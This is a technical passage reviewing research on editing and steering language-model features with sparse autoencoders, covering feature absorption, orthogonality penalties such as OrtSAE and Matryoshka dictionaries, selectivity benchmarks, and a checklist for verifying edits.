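*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates absorption with a feature that fires on every word starting with E except "elephant". Ablating this feature to make the model lose track of the first letter would work on "eagle" but do nothing on "elephant". There the E feature is already off, and the feature for "elephant" carries the first letter instead.

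When absorption is partial, the edit partly fails. As before, let $a$ be the broad direction ("starts with E"), $b$ the narrow one ("elephant") and $\delta$ the degree of absorption. The model's activity on "elephant" is $a + b$, and we want the edit to leave only $b$.

| Degree of absorption $\delta$ | Left after ablating the broad feature | Left after ablating the narrow feature | Left after ablating both |
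| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $b$ | $a$ | 0 |
| 0.5 | $0.5a + b$ | $0.5a$ | 0 |
| 1 | $a + b$ | 0 | 0 |

If there is any absorption, none of these ablations leaves only $b$. Clamping the broad feature to $-\delta$ would leave only $b$, because it subtracts exactly $a$. But on "eagle", where the activity is just $a$, the same setting would subtract too much and leave $-\delta a$, so the right value differs from word to word.

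Re-encoding doesn't reveal the problem. The broad feature's encoder direction is $a - \delta b$, so its input after its own ablation is

$$(a - \delta b) \cdot (\delta a + b) = \delta - \delta = 0$$

The ablation appears complete in the autoencoder at every degree of absorption, even when the whole concept is still there. A probe trained separately to detect the first letter would detect the remaining concept.

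Near-duplicate features that fire in different places also make edits incomplete. Additive steering avoids this because it doesn't depend on which features were active, so incomplete edits are mainly a problem when removing a concept.

### Editing a whole group

The obvious remedy is to edit all the features that represent the concept. O'Neill and colleagues tried this in a search system for scientific papers. The system turns a query into an embedding and returns the ten papers with the closest embeddings, so editing the query's features changes the results.

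They first edited single features, using 50 real queries in each of astronomy and machine learning. For each query, they set one active feature to zero and switched on an inactive one. A language model then compared the results for the original and edited queries and chose, from five options, which features had gone up or down. For comparison, another language model rewrote the query in words to make the same change. When the edited query had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the original, editing features was about 20% more accurate than rewriting.

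O'Neill and colleagues then raised or lowered every feature in a family together. Accuracy was comparable to that for single features, but editing a family beat rewriting the query only when the family was lowered. They suggest that lowering a family suppresses all the related concepts, whereas raising a general concept doesn't require activating every narrow one.

The weekday example shows why raising a group of features can go wrong. All seven day features share the weekday direction $w$, so raising them all by 1 moves the activity seven times as far along $w$ as raising one would, while also pushing it towards all seven days at once. Setting all seven to zero changes only the active ones, and on most tokens at most one is active.

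A family may also leave out the features that matter most for a complete ablation. O'Neill and colleagues built families from co-activation, but a fully absorbed broad feature never fires with the narrow feature that absorbed it. Near-duplicates that fire in different places would be missing for the same reason. A search by cosine similarity could find both kinds but might miss weaker overlaps, like that of the "short" feature. Only 23% to 41% of features, depending on the dictionary, belonged to a family that met the team's standard for interpretability.

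Their accuracy score also measures whether an observer can recognise the intended change. It measures other changes only through the overall similarity to the original query.

### Correcting the edit

O'Neill and colleagues noticed that strong edits to one feature often activated correlated features too. To counter this, they searched for a set of activations that gives the intended pattern after decoding and re-encoding:

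$$\min_{z'} \; \| \mathrm{encode}(\mathrm{decode}(z')) - t \|^2$$

The target $t$ has the edited feature at its new value and every other feature at its old one. The search starts from the original activations and improves them with gradient descent.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, steering $f$ by 5 added the vector $(5, 0)$, which made $g$ fire when $g$ had the matching encoder. Changing the vector to $(5, -1.25)$ keeps $f$'s input at 5 but lowers $g$'s from 3 to 2, which is $g$'s threshold, so $g$ doesn't fire. Producing this vector with the decoder takes activations of about 5.94 for $f$ and −1.56 for $g$, so the corrected edit pushes against $g$ as well as along $f$.

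But the original vector $5d_f$ contained no contribution from $g$. The correction makes the autoencoder's output look right by changing the model's activity, and could remove something later layers use.

In O'Neill and colleagues' test, the search reduced re-encoding error when they switched on a random silent feature, but not when they switched off a random active one, which is the kind of edit that removes a concept. They give no reason for the difference. Their autoencoders use TopK, so a perfect match is usually impossible in both cases, because switching a feature on pushes another out of the top K and switching one off lets another in. The test measured error on text embeddings, so it remains unclear whether the search would reduce side effects in a language model.

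### Steering vectors built from measured effects

In SAE-Targeted Steering, Chalnev and colleagues use the autoencoder to measure what steering does, then design a vector that produces the effect they want. The vector can point in a direction quite different from the target feature's decoder direction.

They took 50,000 decoder directions from a dictionary of about 65,000 features for Gemma-2-2B and steered the model with each. For every direction, they recorded how much the features of a smaller dictionary changed on the generated text. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the change in feature $j$ from a steering vector $s$:

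$$\hat{y}_j = m_j \cdot s + b_j$$

The vector $m_j$ is the direction that raises feature $j$ the most, and $b_j$ is a change that the formula predicts for any steering vector. To target feature $j$, they use

$$s = \frac{m_j}{\|m_j\|} - \frac{\sum_k b_k m_k}{\left\|\sum_k b_k m_k\right\|}$$

and rescale the result to length 1. The second term steers away from the changes that tend to follow any edit.

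The formula does not penalise predicted effects on particular other features. Chalnev and colleagues think the measurements account for these effects indirectly. They set the strength of each of the 50,000 directions so that the model's prediction loss rose by 0.5. A direction that disturbs many features reaches that limit at a lower strength, so its measured effect on the target is also smaller.

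They tested the vectors on nine topics, such as weddings and London. A language model rated each text for topic and coherence, and the score is the product of the two ratings, scaled from 0 to 1. The table gives each method's average score over the topics, using the best strength for that method.

| Steering vector | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature's own decoder direction | 0.129 | 0.218 |
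| Difference between average activations | 0.217 | 0.253 |
| Built from measured effects | 0.360 | 0.338 |

In the smaller model, about a quarter of the gain over the decoder direction comes from London, where the score rose from 0.006 to 0.538. In the larger model, the difference between average activations did better on four of the nine topics and tied on one.

Chalnev and colleagues also tried, without success, to isolate the edit more directly by using the linear formula to solve for the steering vector whose predicted effects across all features came closest to the desired ones. The method averaged only 0.120 in the smaller model, slightly worse than the plain decoder direction. The predictions were apparently accurate enough to find a strong direction for the target but not to cancel its side effects.

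The ratings cover only topic and coherence, so the better scores aren't evidence that fewer other features changed. Part of the coherence may also be spurious, because steering away from the general changes made texts mention more names, and the team suspects that the language model doing the rating may favour such texts.

Measuring 50,000 directions would also take about 45 million passages, at the 896 per direction that the team used for single features. To avoid measuring every new feature, the team learned one rotation that turns decoder directions into effective steering vectors. The rotated directions averaged 0.312 in the smaller model, which kept most of the gain.

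### Training dictionaries with less overlap

Instead of repairing edits, researchers can try to train dictionaries whose features overlap less. Korznikov and colleagues add a penalty for close neighbours to the training objective. At each step, they divide the features at random into chunks of 8,192, find each feature's most similar neighbour within its chunk, and penalise

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_i \left( \max_{j \neq i} \cos(d_i, d_j) \right)^2$$

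where $n$ is the number of features and $j$ ranges over the same chunk as $i$. Using chunks avoids comparing all 2 billion or so pairs in a dictionary of 65,536 features. Any two features share a chunk about one step in eight, so the penalty still reaches every close pair many times during training.

They also wanted to reduce composition, in which independent concepts such as "red" and "square" merge into one feature for red squares. Like absorption, composition produces a feature that overlaps with others.

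The paper compares its method, OrtSAE, with BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. With OrtSAE, the average similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour was 2.7 times lower than with BatchTopK and 1.5 times lower than with Matryoshka. With about 70 features active per token, OrtSAE reduced absorption by 65% and composition by 15% compared with traditional dictionaries. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with BatchTopK, but the model predicted about equally well from the reconstructed activity.

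A Matryoshka dictionary, named after the Russian nesting dolls, reduces absorption in another way. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the training method: several dictionaries of increasing size share their features, and each must reconstruct the input by itself. As *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) writes it, the dictionary of size $m$ uses only the first $m$ features:

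$$\hat{x}^{(m)} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i d_i$$

Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with E" feature but not the "elephant" one. If the broad feature fires fully on "elephant", the smallest dictionary reconstructs $a$ but misses $b$, giving a squared error of 1. If the narrow feature has absorbed the broad one, the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing and the error is 2. Full absorption reduces the sparsity penalty used earlier by $0.59\lambda$, which outweighs the extra error only when $\lambda$ is large.

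Korznikov and colleagues, who developed the competing method OrtSAE, report that Matryoshka training takes about 50% more computation than traditional training and explains about 2% less of the variance than OrtSAE. They also cite work showing that Matryoshka's smaller dictionaries tend to merge correlated features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that Matryoshka training doesn't ensure that the same useful features reappear in different training runs.

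Penalising every pair of similar features may be too crude, because some related concepts have similar directions. *MetaSAEs* (2026) instead penalises a feature if a few other directions can reconstruct it. For example, an equal mixture of four perpendicular directions has a similarity of 0.5 with each, but the four together reconstruct it exactly. Two distinct concepts can also have a similarity of 0.5 when neither is a mixture of other features.

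*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises the overlap between one feature's encoder direction and another's decoder direction, $e_i \cdot d_j$. This overlap determines spillover on re-encoding, so the penalty targets spillover more directly than a penalty on decoder similarity would. But it applies only to the broad features at the top of a hierarchy, and it was meant to avoid redundant features. The reported benefit is that fewer features go unused.

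### Does less overlap make edits more selective?

Lower cosine similarity is a property of the dictionary, so it can't show by itself that edits have fewer side effects. Zhang and Wang make a similar point about their own criteria, which include low redundancy. They say a dictionary must meet these criteria to be useful for interventions, but the result also depends on how later layers use the features.

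Korznikov and colleagues ran several tests that involve selectivity from SAEBench, a standard collection. In spurious correlation removal, researchers ablate features to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, and OrtSAE improved on traditional dictionaries by 6%. Two other tests measure selectivity more directly. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether ablating the features for one category harms only that category's classifier. RAVEL checks whether an edit can change one fact about something, such as a city's country, without changing other facts. On both, OrtSAE did about as well as existing methods, even though its features are much less similar to one another.

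Matryoshka dictionaries have more overlap than OrtSAE, but according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* they tend to be the best or nearly the best at removing a targeted concept. This would make sense if removal depends more on keeping broad features intact than on pushing all neighbours apart.

Miller and colleagues tested how an orthogonality penalty affects feature edits. They fine-tuned four copies of a 65,536-feature dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, one without a penalty and three with increasingly strong penalties. They then froze each decoder and fine-tuned the language model around it, so that all the model's activity passed through the autoencoder.

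For the test, they found 12 features for male first names and took 30 word problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. In each problem, they switched off the feature for the name in the text and added the direction for another name. Trying all combinations gave 3,960 cases. Ideally, the model would use the new name and otherwise write the same solution.

| | No penalty | Weak | Medium | Strong |
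| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap with the unedited text | 0.763 | 0.746 | 0.730 | 0.773 |
| Change in the features used | 0.222 | 0.254 | 0.235 | 0.214 |

The first row is the share of the unedited text that reappears in the same order in the edited text. The second compares how often each feature appears in the two texts, where 0 means no difference.

The new name appeared in 74.9% of cases with the strongest penalty, compared with 62.2% without one. Accuracy on the problems didn't differ significantly. So the penalty clearly made the swap more reliable, but the evidence that it left everything else unchanged is weaker. The strongest penalty reduced the change in features by only 0.008, and the two milder penalties increased it. Miller and colleagues also describe the difference in text overlap between the strongest penalty and no penalty as significant, but the two confidence intervals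 share a small range of values.

These intervals cover only variation between test cases, not between training runs, because the team trained one model per setting. The weak penalty raised the change in features by four times as much as the strong one lowered it, so differences between training runs could account for the improvement. However, the change in features was also smaller with the strongest penalty in tests that swapped places and animals.

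Changing a name is also an easy case, because the name doesn't affect the answer. Miller and colleagues retrained the language model to fit the dictionary, so their results may not apply to a low-overlap dictionary trained for an existing model.

Even cleanly swapping one feature for another can have an unexpected result. When the feature for "Mike" was replaced with one for aquarium capacity, the model wrote about Aquaman and still solved the problem. Later layers had turned the new concept into something that made sense as the subject of the sentence.

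### Crowded features or isolated ones?

Choosing which features to edit, instead of retraining the dictionary, involves a trade-off. Crowded features usually needed a weaker push than others in Khan and colleagues' tests, but they may cause more disturbance when pushed equally hard.

In Miller and colleagues' simplified model, the total squared disturbance is the squared strength times the sum of the squared similarities, which suggests how this could balance out. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions, and features outside the 50 nearest have only chance-level similarity. The table compares two made-up features.

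| | Crowded feature | Isolated feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity with each of the 50 nearest | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Sum of squared similarities | 11.6 | 7.6 |
| Disturbance at strength 3 | 104 | 68 |
| Disturbance at strength 5 | 290 | 190 |

If the crowded feature works at strength 3 and the isolated one needs 5, the isolated feature causes more total disturbance (190 against 104). It causes less only if it needs less than about 1.24 times the crowded feature's strength. That ratio could be quite different in a real autoencoder with thresholds. But reducing the strength lowers the disturbance to every feature, whereas choosing an isolated feature mainly avoids disturbing close neighbours.

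Whether an edit should avoid changing those neighbours depends on its purpose. If they carry the same concept, someone steering towards that concept will want them to change too. Someone who wants "Monday" without "Tuesday" has more reason to leave them unchanged. Crowding is more of a drawback when removing a concept, because ablating a single feature is likely to leave part of the concept behind.

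### How to check an edit

Until someone tests selectivity more thoroughly, it makes sense to check each important edit. The procedure below covers the main ways an edit can do too much or too little.

1. Choose a feature by its effect on the output as well as by its label. Screening by geometry can shorten the list of candidates, but it can't replace testing the edit.
2. Look for other features that carry the concept. Search by decoder similarity, and also collect texts where the concept is present but the chosen feature is silent, to see which features fire there.
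3. Add the reconstruction error back after the edit, as Jørgensen and Hansen do, so that losing it doesn't look like a side effect.
4. Find the lowest strength that works for this particular feature. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned strength separately for each feature, on different responses from those they used for the final score.
5. Re-encode the activity with and without the edit, and compare near neighbours with distant features that are active equally often. Don't just encode the steering vector by itself, which *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) warns can be misleading. One reason is that an encoder can't report negative amounts, so it would show nothing for a vector that pushes against a feature.
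6. If the aim was to remove a concept, test for it with a separately trained probe and in the model's answers. Include texts on which the ablated feature was already off.
7. Test the output on new prompts, including tasks unrelated to the concept, and repeat the test with a random direction of the same length to see how much damage any push of that size does.
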